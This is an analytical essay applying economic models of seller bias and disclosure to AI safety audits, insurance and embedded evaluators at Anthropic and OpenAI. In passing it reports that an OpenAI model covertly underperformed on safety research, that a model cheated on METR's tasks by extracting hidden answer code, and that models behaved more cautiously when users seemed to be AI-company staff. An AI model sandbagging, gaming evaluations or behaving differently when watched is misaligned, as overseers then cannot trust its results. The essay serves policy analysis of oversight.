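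Samuelson and Bazerman also found that people reached more agreements than game theory predicts for fully rational players. They concluded that the negotiators' behaviour was bad for the individuals but good for the group. This is probably the closest thing to experimental support for the efficiency argument, but sellers' mistakes don't explain all of the gain. In another version, the company was worth 50% more to the buyer than to the owner, as in Akerlof's example, so a buyer who named the price would lose on average with any bid above zero. When the owner accepts a bid of 60, the buyer loses 15 on average and the owner gains 30, so the buyer's mistake leaves the two of them better off by 15 in total.

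### How strong does the bias have to be?

We can use Madarász's model to calculate how much bias would make every owner in the "30 more" version ask for exactly the buyer's value. Suppose buyers trust prices, so they take a price of 50 to mean that the company is worth 50 to them. They accept any price up to 130, which is what the best company is worth to them. The owner of a worthless company is the most tempted to take advantage of their trust.

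1. The honest price for a company worth nothing to its owner is 30. Any buyer will pay that, including one who knows the truth, so the owner gains 30 for certain.
2. The most profitable dishonest price is 130. A buyer who does not know the truth will pay it, and one who does will refuse.
3. The owner thinks that the buyer knows the truth with probability w, and so expects to gain (1 − w) × 130 by asking 130.
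4. Honesty is at least as profitable if (1 − w) × 130 is no more than 30. This requires w to be at least 10/13, or about 0.77.

Owners of better companies need less bias to price honestly, because they have less room to overcharge. For a company worth q to its owner, the condition is that (1 − w) × (130 − q) is at most 30. An owner whose company is worth 50 needs a w of at least 0.625, and one whose company is worth 90 needs only 0.25. The experiment therefore does not show that half of the owners had a bias of 0.77 or more. Many could have priced honestly with much less, and some may have doubted that any buyer would pay 130.

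A strong enough bias makes the market much more efficient. Suppose that, without bias, all owners who sell do so at the same price. That price cannot be above 60, because the companies on sale at 60 are worth an average of 30 to their owners and 60 to buyers. Owners keep companies worth more than 60 to them, so 40% of the possible sales do not happen. Honest pricing allows every possible sale to happen. Sellers get the whole gain because each buyer pays exactly what the company is worth to them.

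The requirement of 10/13 is demanding, and the least biased owner of a bad company must meet it, not just the average one. If the average w is 0.8 but a few owners of worthless companies have a w of 0, those few will ask 130. Buyers can then no longer be sure that a company offered at 130 is a good one, and they should start to refuse that price.

The exact figure depends on the range of quality, R, and the gain from each sale, m. Honest pricing requires w to be at least R / (R + m). With a gain of 30, that is about 0.77 for a range of 100 and 0.97 for a range of 1,000. If the worst product is far more dangerous than the best and the gain from each sale is modest, the bias would have to be almost complete.

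### Honest prices without any bias

Sellers can also have ordinary commercial reasons to price honestly, such as buyers refusing high prices more often than low ones. For this to make unbiased owners price honestly in the company experiment, the chance of a sale would have to fall from 100% at a price of 30 to about 4% at 130. Fewer than a third of all companies would then sell, so this kind of honesty is very wasteful. It also does not explain the experiment, because buyers there accepted honest prices almost uniformly.

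*Good, Better, Best* (Baye and Harbaugh, 2021) describes the same difficulty in ordinary markets. A high price can prove high quality if it deters so many buyers that a seller of poor goods would rather charge less and sell more. But the seller of poor goods then earns more than the seller of good ones, so there is no reason to make good ones.

Economists have looked for less costly ways to keep prices honest, and several of these methods rely on buyers knowing something about the product. *Prices as Signals of Product Quality* (Wolinsky, 1983) showed that prices can reveal quality exactly if buyers receive some information about each product. Each price has to be above the cost of making the product, and this mark-up has to be larger when buyers' information is poorer. The mark-up gives an honest seller something to lose. The gain m in the formula above plays much the same role, because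 a larger m reduces the bias that honest pricing requires.

Baye and Harbaugh add a method that needs no informed buyers. A company that sells a better and a worse version of a product could cheat by swapping their prices. But if the better version costs more to make and sells in smaller numbers, the company would then have to supply the expensive version to the larger group of customers, and it would lose money. Buyers who can see both prices can therefore trust them. An AI company with a cheap model and a more carefully safeguarded one might be in this position if the safeguards raise the cost of each sale.

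### Adding real checks

In Madarász's model, the seller only imagines that the buyer knows the truth. In practice, some buyers do learn it by running tests or hiring an auditor. The calculation can be extended to include these buyers, but no experiment has tested the result.

Let d be the verification probability, the chance that the buyer discovers the true quality before paying. The seller knows d but has a bias of w, which means the seller believes the buyer already knows the true quality with probability w. The seller therefore estimates the probability that the buyer will know the true quality before paying as w + (1 − w)d, and honest pricing requires this estimate to be at least 10/13. If w is 0.3, d has to be at least about 0.67.

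| Seller's bias (w) | Chance of discovery needed (d) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.23 |
| 0.77 | 0 |

Bias and verification can therefore substitute for each other, but not at a constant rate. A bias of 0.3 reduces the checking needed by only 10 percentage points, while an increase from 0.5 to 0.7 reduces it by about 31 points. Unless sellers are very biased, buyers still have to do most of the checking they would need with unbiased sellers.

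The result depends on several assumptions:

- The seller knows the product's true quality, which is not always true of AI developers.
- Buyers who do not check believe the price. This is reasonable only if nearly all sellers meet the condition.
- A check costs nothing and gives the right answer. Tests of AI systems are expensive and can miss things, which lowers d.
- The seller knows how likely a check is to succeed. A developer that thinks auditors are less capable than they are will need more bias, or more checking, to stay honest.
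- A seller who is found out loses the sale and nothing else.

Changing the last assumption makes a big difference. Suppose a seller who is caught asking 130 for a worthless company also pays a fine of 130. The seller's estimate of the chance that the buyer knows then has to be only 100/260, or about 0.38. With a bias of 0.3, the necessary d falls from 0.67 to 0.12. A penalty of this size, which a regulator can set, lowers the necessary d far more than a moderate bias does.

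Bias and verification also differ when a seller is less biased than everyone thought. Suppose buyers find out the truth 67% of the time because they expect sellers to have a w of 0.3. An unbiased owner of a worthless company can expect about 43 from asking 130, compared with 30 from the honest price, and so will cheat. The checks still protect two thirds of the buyers, while a market that relied on bias alone would protect none.

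All these results also require the seller to name the price. When the buyer named it in the experiment's "30 more" version, the owner's best reply was to accept any bid above the company's value to the owner. That reply did not depend on what the owner thought the buyer knew, so the owners' curse of knowledge, however strong, could not have changed which companies sold. A rational buyer would have bid 30 and bought 30% of the companies. According to *Projection Equilibrium*, 70% of buyers bid between 50 and 80, which led to more sales but left those who bid above 60 with an expected loss.

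## Who sets the price in AI safety audits and insurance, and what can auditors see?

A seller's bias can change what is sold in a market only if the seller has some say over the terms. In the share issues that Camerer and colleagues had in mind, the investment bank underwriting the shares knows more than the investors and sets the price they pay. An insurance underwriter also sets a price, but usually knows less about the risk than the customer does.

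### The roles compared

In AI, several parties share the work that the bank does alone.

| | Share issue (1989) | AI product | AI safety claim | AI insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows most? | The bank | The developer | The developer | The developer, then the customer applying for cover |
| Who sets the terms? | The bank | The developer | The developer words the claim and the auditor gives an opinion on it | The insurer |
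| Who loses if the terms are wrong? | Investors who overpay, or the bank if the shares do not sell | Customers who overpay, and anyone the product harms | Anyone who relied on the claim | The insurer up to the policy's limit, then the customer and the victims |

The sale of an AI product is closest to the 1989 case, because the developer both knows more and sets the price. But that price also has to cover computing costs and compete with rivals' prices, so a developer who thinks customers can see a flaw may not be able to cut it much. The wording of a safety claim is much easier to change, so if the bias has any effect in AI, it is probably more likely to affect the wording than the price.

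A bank that misprices a share offering finds out quickly, because the shares either fail to sell or jump on the first day of trading. A developer that overstates its system's safety may not find out for years, because rare failures provide little evidence. The developer therefore has less feedback to correct the mistake, whether it comes from bias or something else.

The auditor does not set the price, and an auditor's opinion affects the terms only if customers, insurers or regulators act on it. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues that outside testers alone cannot change how companies behave. Bogen thinks they also need measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a rule that companies must fix what the testers find.

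In insurance, the less-informed side sets the price, which removes most of the effect of the curse of knowledge. Suppose a careful company expects its AI agent to cause losses of $20,000 a year and would pay up to $30,000 for cover, while a careless company expects losses of $100,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge at least $60,000 to break even if both buy, so the careful company refuses. If the careful company has a bias weight of 0.5, it thinks the insurer can partly see how careful it is and expects a quote of $40,000. The quote is still $60,000, and the company still refuses. Its bias could change the premium only by changing what it tells the insurer before the quote.

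### The developer's estimate may be wrong

The traders in the 1989 experiments knew what each company had earned, so the closer their prices came to their private information, the more accurate the prices were. A developer has only an estimate of how safe its system is, so even if bias makes its claims match that estimate completely, they will be no more accurate than the estimate.

Suppose the true chance of a serious failure is 12% and outsiders would guess 2%. As in the wine example, assume the developer admits to as much risk as it thinks outsiders can already see. The table shows the risk it would admit to.

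| Developer's own estimate | No bias (w = 0) | w = 0.5 | Complete bias (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| 1% | 2% | 1.5% | 1% |
| 30% | 2% | 16% | 30% |

If the developer's tests have found most of the problem, the bias makes the safety claim more accurate. If the tests have missed it and left the staff too confident, the bias makes the claim less accurate than an outsider's guess. If the staff are far too worried, the claim is more accurate with half the bias than with all of it.

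These are single cases. For the average over many claims, assume that the developer knows everything outsiders know and that its estimates do not lean either way. Then:

average squared error of the claim = D² + (1 − w)² × G²

Here D is the typical error in the developer's own estimate, and G is the typical gap between the developer's estimate and the outsiders' (both are root-mean-square averages). The bias can shrink only the G term. In the 1989 markets D was zero, so complete bias would have removed the whole error. If D is 6 percentage points and G is 4, the claim's typical error is 7.2 points with no bias, 6.3 with a bias of 0.5 and 6 with complete bias, because most of the error comes from the developer's own estimate.

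D is probably large for the worst risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests for this, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had been doing worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it.

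Developers also revise their estimates. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic judged its own safety less favourably in August 2026 than in February. Some of the change may be due to newer models rather than an earlier mistake.

The formula also assumes that the estimates are not systematically too high or too low, and there is some reason to doubt this. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. A developer's staff may therefore see slightly better behaviour than their customers do. If this made an estimate of safety too high,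 the error would carry over into the claim, and a stronger bias would carry over more of it.

### Harm to people outside the deal

Camerer and colleagues counted a move in prices towards the full-information outcome as an improvement. That is reasonable for wine, because the buyer drinks it. An AI system can harm people who had no part in the sale, and a price that a fully informed buyer and seller agree on can still leave out that harm.

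Suppose the unsafe system from the earlier example, which is worth 40 to the buyer and 20 to the seller, also causes an average of 30 in harm to other people. With full information, the two sides might agree on a price of 30 and gain 10 each. Everyone else loses 30, so the sale makes society worse off by 10. No amount of bias in the seller would prevent the sale, because both sides already know the truth and want the deal.

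Liability can make the seller include the harm in its price. If the seller expects a court to make it pay the 30, its minimum price rises from 20 to 50. The buyer will not pay that, so the sale does not happen. Liability works less well when victims cannot prove what caused the harm, or when the damage is more than the company can pay.

The bias might still help outsiders by accident. When biased sellers bring safe systems back to the market at 85, a buyer who can tell from the prices which systems are safe gains 15 from a safe system and nothing from an unsafe one priced at 40. If each buyer needs only one system, buyers will choose the safe one, which also benefits the people an unsafe system might have harmed.

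Possible harm to outsiders also matters in deciding who should do the auditing. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes for high-risk products and services, mostly in the United States. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where third parties could suffer serious harm, where the risks were uncertain, and where checking a company's claims was costly or involved sensitive information. In aviation, public bodies help design audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only oversee the auditors.

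Stein and colleagues recommend that governments take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models and leave most audits of management and security to private firms under public oversight. Their study describes who does the auditing in each industry but does not measure whether the audits work, so the case for copying aviation depends on how similar the risks are.

### A few developers and a few auditors

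Unlike an asset in the 1989 markets, a safety claim has no rival bidders to correct its author's bias. Three providers also supply the models behind most AI agents, so one provider's mistake affects a large part of the market.

On the other hand, the same people deal with each other repeatedly, which gives both sides a chance to learn. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review in which it anticipated changes to the public report. A company that goes through this several times should get better at guessing what a reader needs. The experiments on feedback only modestly support this, but none of them let people discuss their mistakes with the person they had misjudged.

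A developer that deals repeatedly with the same auditor also has a reason to be honest that does not depend on bias. If the auditor catches it overstating one result, the auditor will trust its next report less. This loss of trust works like the fine in the previous section, which greatly reduced how much checking honest pricing needed.

But auditors also have something to lose. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who work alongside a company's employees and go drinking with them on Fridays find it hard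 to criticise the company.

An auditor who audits several developers also learns things that none of them knows. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR could compare the four companies, while each company knew mainly about itself. In the 1989 formula, the auditor knows nothing that the developer does not, so the formula does not fit a meeting between METR and one of these companies well.

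### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose audits partly to counter the adverse selection they see among developers. An audit shows which companies are careful, so customers can choose them and insurers can offer better terms to businesses that use their models. This requires wide participation. Audits take money and staff time, and if only the responsible companies volunteer, they take on another burden that their less careful rivals avoid.

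How much an audit reveals depends on how deep it goes. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, questioned from outside, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff |
| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internal workings; full safety documents; records of computing use and past incidents; staff from several departments |
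| 3. High | Several years | The internal workings of all models, and any area of concern |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | The company's systems, hardware and management, closely enough to detect active deception |

Auditors at the first two levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. An omission caused by the curse of knowledge is a mistake, so audits at either level could find it in principle, though the second level seems much better suited to this. A first-level auditor relies heavily on the company's written statements, which would leave out a caveat that everyone at the company takes for granted. A second-level auditor repeats some of the company's tests and interviews people in different departments, and so is more likely to find the missing fact.

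In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought the first level was achievable and expected the second to be achievable by mid-2026. They judged the third and fourth not yet feasible. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only the same access as any customer.

A narrow audit can also be accurate but misleading, because an auditor may correctly find that the main public product is well protected while a riskier system runs elsewhere. Anthropic's own August report contained an example. According to The Next Web, Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters switched off. An auditor who tested only the public product could have given its filters the highest rating without learning about these exchanges.

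### Working inside the company

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised similar access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explained that such evaluators could watch models during training, follow decisions about their release and speak directly to employees. The company acknowledged that there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

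Anthropic began giving METR this "employee-like" access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. Anthropic can require the removal of certain sensitive details, but Amodei said that it could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

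OpenAI announced its own programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers) and Goodfire (which studies the internal workings of models). The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI had already said in September that it wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

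Two of the assessors described their terms in some detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project to find out whether models try to subvert the methods OpenAI uses to align and control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers six weeks of work on OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment for this work and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

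| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people, from October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Internal tools and "employee-like" access | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
| What the developer can hold back | Certain sensitive details | Confidential information | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
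| What the assessor can publish | Its conclusions, without a veto | Its findings, and the conditions and limits of its work | Its findings, what access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

METR's position at Anthropic looks closest to the second level defined by Brundage and colleagues. Transluce has some of the documents that belong to the second level, but its six-week timeframe is closer to the first.

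Critics think OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but considers the programme a retreat from employee-level access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

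These limits matter more if the curse of knowledge leads staff to leave things out of formal documents. Colleagues are more likely to mention in a chat that a test lasted only two days, because the subject comes up when they plan the next one. Chiodo similarly told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents may get no further than one with none, and mainly needs access to people.

### What METR could see and readers could not

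METR's work on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the clearest example of what deeper access adds. Faster research matters for safety because an AI that can improve its successors might advance faster than people can check it. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public August report described a large speed-up, but less than double.

METR also read the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that research was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

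The public wording sounded more certain than the private wording, though it was not false. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had trouble reaching that second conclusion. This is only one case, but it does not fit the hope that a developer's public claims will track its private evidence because its staff assume outsiders can see that evidence.

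In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

An auditor in this position also has private knowledge, so it may be subject to the curse of knowledge too. After weeks with the full evidence, METR's staff could easily overestimate how convincing their report is to someone who has seen only the public part. The table is a sensible precaution because filling it in makes them check what evidence the reader has.

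### The White House accord and state laws

For now, what auditors can see in the United States depends mostly on what developers agree to show them. Anthropic and other AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, released on September 29, 2026. According to Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*, the accord calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outside auditors or evaluators judge whether the controls work. It also calls for an independent board committee to oversee the findings and the company's response.

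The accord does not define who is qualified to carry out these assessments, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai warns that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is still a good one. As in the used-car market, if customers cannot tell a demanding audit from an easy one, developers have little reason to pay more for the demanding one.

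State laws go further. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's law, SB 53, as letting companies design their own safety practices and requiring them to disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies powers to check their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The requirement should increase participation, because a careless developer covered by the law could not decline to be audited.

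### Which gaps the new access closes

The new arrangements mainly improve auditors' access to unpublished test results. METR has read a private risk report, and Transluce will see internal tests along with transcripts of earlier runs. An auditor can use the transcripts to judge how hard the testers tried, by counting the attempts and assessing the skill behind them. Transluce can also run some of its own tests on the same models.

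Auditors' access to training history is less complete. Apollo Research will look at whether training rewards models for subverting control, and Transluce will see transcripts from training runs. But Transluce's agreement with OpenAI does not cover the training data, which an auditor would need to check directly whether a model had already seen the test questions. Transluce can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

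Incidents inside the company remain the hardest to learn about. The evidence of a near miss is often in chat messages and a few employees' memories, which OpenAI's assessors either cannot access or can access only through approved people. Auditors also cannot ask about an incident without some hint that it happened. Anthropic's arrangement with METR looks better here because it is closer to ordinary employment, though six people can follow only a small part of what a large company does.

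No form of access reveals what the developer does not know. METR reports that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it. Auditors can bring an outside perspective and experience of other companies, so they may notice something the staff have missed. They may also come to share the developer's uncertainty, which is still more accurate than false confidence.

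Customers and insurers gain the least when an auditor learns what a developer knows, because the auditor still knows more than everyone who relies on the audit. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A bank that uses an OpenAI model, and the bank's insurer, will get the version that OpenAI has had a chance to redact.

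## Does the bias lead developers to tell auditors too little?

Even an auditor who works inside a company depends on what its staff mention, and they may leave out whatever seems obvious to them. The founder-and-investor model of Banerjee and colleagues helps to work out when the curse of knowledge would lead staff to tell auditors less and when it would lead them to tell more.

### A founder who can pay for a report

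A founder has a project, and an investor decides whether to fund it. The return depends on two numbers, x and θ (the Greek letter theta). The founder already knows x, which could stand for the skill of the team. Nobody yet knows θ, which could stand for future demand. Each is equally likely to be anything between −1 and 1, and the project's return is

βθ + (1 − β)x

where β (beta) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much θ matters compared with x.

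While θ is unknown, the founder can pay for a report that will give the investor the sum s = x + θ, but cannot report x by itself. A drug start-up, for example, could run clinical trials. The report is always truthful, but the investor can't tell from a high sum which of the two numbers is high.

The founder's bias is to believe that, with probability w, the investor already knows x, when in fact the investor never does. The investor is fully rational and takes into account that only some founders pay for a report. Banerjee and colleagues mainly study outcomes in which the founder pays only if x is above one threshold, and the investor funds the project only if there is a report and s is above another.

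Multiplying everything by 100 makes x, θ and the return all run from −100 to 100. In this numerical example, the founder and the investor split any gain or loss equally, and the report costs the founder 10.

### When the investor needs to know x

If β is 0, the return is x, so the founder knows exactly what the investor wants to know. Banerjee and colleagues call this case private knowledge about the content of the message.

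An unbiased founder compares half of x with the report's cost of 10 and pays for it if x is above 20. A founder with a bias of 0.5 thinks there is an even chance that the investor knows x and will fund a good project without the report. The report then seems only half as useful, and the founder pays for it only if x is above 40. Projects with x between 20 and 40 would have made money for both sides, but the investor never hears about them. With a bias of 0.8, the threshold reaches 100 and no founder pays.

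In general, the threshold is c/(1 − w), where c is the cost of the report divided by the founder's share of the return. More bias lowers both sides' payoffs. The founder saves money on reports but loses more than that from missed investments.

### When x only helps to interpret the report

If β is 1, the return is θ and no longer depends on x. But an investor who knew x could subtract it from s and learn θ exactly. In this case, Banerjee and colleagues describe knowledge of x as private knowledge about the context of the message.

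If a founder's x is low, the sum will be lower than the investor expects, and the investor will attribute the shortfall to θ. An unbiased founder therefore pays for the report only if x is above about 11. The investor assumes that x is about 55, halfway between 11 and 100, and funds the project if s is higher than that.

A biased founder worries less about this, because an investor who knew x would allow for it. With a bias of 0.5, the founder pays if x is above about −26, and with a bias of 0.8, every founder pays. On the original scale from −1 to 1, the threshold is 1 − 2√((1 − 4c)/(1 − w)) when c is between w/4 and 1/4, where w is the bias and c is 0.2 in this example.

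| What the founder knows | Bias (w) | Chance of a report | Investor's average gain | Founder's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0 | 40% | 12 | 8 |
| Content | 0.5 | 30% | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| Content | 0.8 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Context | 0 | 45% | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| Context | 0.5 | 63% | 6.9 | 0.5 |
| Context | 0.8 | 100% | 8.3 | −1.7 |

In the context case, the investor makes better decisions when the founder is more biased. Each report becomes harder to interpret, because x could be almost anything, and the average return on a project with a report falls from 23 with no bias to 17 with a bias of 0.8. But reports also become more than twice as common, which outweighs this. The founder pays for all of them and ends up worse off, losing money on average once the bias exceeds two thirds.

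The two sides' combined gain is highest at a moderate bias, where 4αc(1 − w) = w(1 − 4c) and α is the investor's share of the return. In this example that is a bias of two thirds, which raises the combined gain from about 6.0 to 7.7. A moderate bias helps because the founder pays the full cost of a report but gets only half of the benefit, so an unbiased founder pays for too few reports. The best level of bias is much lower when reports are cheap. It is about one sixth with the values that Banerjee and colleagues use for their own graphs (a cost of 5 and a 40% share for the investor).

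### Mixed cases

Most private knowledge is probably a mixture of content and context. If β is one half, the return is half of s, so the investor learns everything that matters from the report. The two effects still don't cancel out. In the example, bias makes no difference if the report costs less than 6.25, but at a cost of 10, a bias of 0.5 cuts the chance of a report from 37% to 11%.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that bias increases disclosure only when β exceeds a threshold above one half and costs fall in a middle range. The hopeful result therefore applies only if most of the private knowledge is context.

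They also vary the investor's share of the return. A larger share gives the founder less reason to pay for a report, so even the investor does best with a share well below 100%. In the content case, the combined gain always falls as the investor's share grows. In the context case, a biased founder who keeps nearly all of the return pays for too many reports, and giving the investor a larger share corrects this up to a point.

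### More results with less explanation

The founder in the 2026 model can only pay for the report or stay silent. In the paper's March 2023 version, Banerjee and colleagues let the better-informed person choose separately how precise to make a report and how much effort to put into explaining its context. Both sides in that version want the same outcome.

A biased person explains less if only the explanation can vary, but if only the report can vary, they make it more precise because they expect the other side to understand it well enough to use it. When both can vary, bias always makes the report more precise. As the bias grows, the amount of explanation can rise at first, because a better report is more worth explaining, but it falls once the bias is strong enough (about 0.5 in one numerical example).

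This seems closer to how AI companies report on safety, since a developer can publish a test score with or without explaining how it got the score. A strongly biased developer might test carefully and publish many results while explaining hardly any of them. The context case in the 2026 paper predicts more reports, but the investor still never learns x.

### Two examples from AI safety

Suppose a developer's staff know that a safety filter misses dangerous requests written in a certain code. This gap is relevant to an auditor assessing how well the filter works, but staff who think any competent auditor would find it may not bother to report it.

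Knowledge of how the developer ran a test for dangerous abilities is context. The score depends partly on what the model can do and partly on how hard the testers pushed it, much as s depends on both θ and x. Giving the model only one attempt at each task doesn't change how dangerous it is, but it does change what a low score means. Staff who think the auditor will allow for this should be more willing to publish the score.

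Context can greatly change how a result should be read. METR (2026) tried to measure how long software tasks can be, in human working time, before OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fails half of them. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers neither figure a robust measurement. A reader who saw only one of them could not have known how much it depended on the way METR counted cheating.

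### Where the comparison breaks down

A known gap in a filter is bad news, and in the outcome described so far, founders pay to report only good news, with or without the bias. But Banerjee and colleagues show that the content case also has an opposite outcome, in which the investor funds the project unless a report arrives, and the founder pays to report only to prevent a bad investment. With the same numbers as before, an unbiased founder warns the investor if x is below −20, while a founder with a bias of 0.5 warns only if x is below −40. The biased founder therefore lets projects between −40 and −20 go ahead, and both sides lose money.

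That better matches an auditor who approves a system unless the developer reports a problem. It works only because the founder shares the loss. A developer that expects to profit from a sale even if the filter fails has no such reason to warn anyone, so the bias makes no difference.

In the model, the founder also commits to the report before anyone knows what it will show, and cannot alter it. Developers usually see their test results before deciding what to publish. The model fits better when a developer agrees to an outside test in advance, although the developer may still control what gets published. METR notes that OpenAI had a legal right to block any conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on non-public information, though METR did not change its conclusions as a result of OpenAI's review.

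The investor in the model knows which founders pay for reports, and so in effect knows how biased they are. An auditor would struggle to learn how biased a developer is, and may misjudge what a missing report means. In the model, only the founder bears the cost of disclosure, whereas a detailed account of a safeguard can also harm the public by helping an attacker. Where the law requires a report, the developer has to provide one but can still explain its results badly.

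The largest difference from the model is probably that an auditor can ask questions, whereas the investor sees either s or nothing and then has to decide. How much asking helps depends on whether the auditor knows what to ask.

### What safety reports leave out

Developers publish the results of their safety tests in documents called system cards or model cards. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, reviewed three of these from spring 2025, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They checked the reporting of tests of chemical and biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon against *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard published later that year that lists what outsiders need to know to judge such tests.

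All three reports completely failed the same seven of the 23 criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of how the testers had tried to draw out the model's abilities, or the results that would have led the company to a different conclusion. Each of the other 16 criteria was at least partly met by one or more of the reports. Reed and colleagues chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time, so other companies' reports probably did worse.

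One of their examples shows how an unexplained detail can mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a test of virology skills. It disclosed that the models only had to pick a single correct answer to each question. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder format in which a model has to find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden the improvement, and a reader could hardly have guessed this from the tied scores. OpenAI can't be blamed for not following a recommendation that hadn't been published yet. It also clearly explained a change of format for another test in the same report.

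Gemini's report compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the rest. Someone who read only the report would learn that the model had improved, but not that it did about as well as experts or better.

Zach Stein-Perlman is harsher on the same companies in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He argues that they publish results that often look alarming without explaining why they think the model is safe. OpenAI, for example, reported that its models matched or beat experts on most of its biology tests and were on the cusp of a high-risk threshold, but did not explain how it knew they were still below it.

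Some of Stein-Perlman's examples involve poor testing, which is a separate problem. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, and on one set the model's score rose from 5% to 100%. If Meta's staff did not know their methods were weak, the curse of knowledge cannot explain why they didn't tell anyone. A fuller description of the tests might still have let an outsider spot the weakness.

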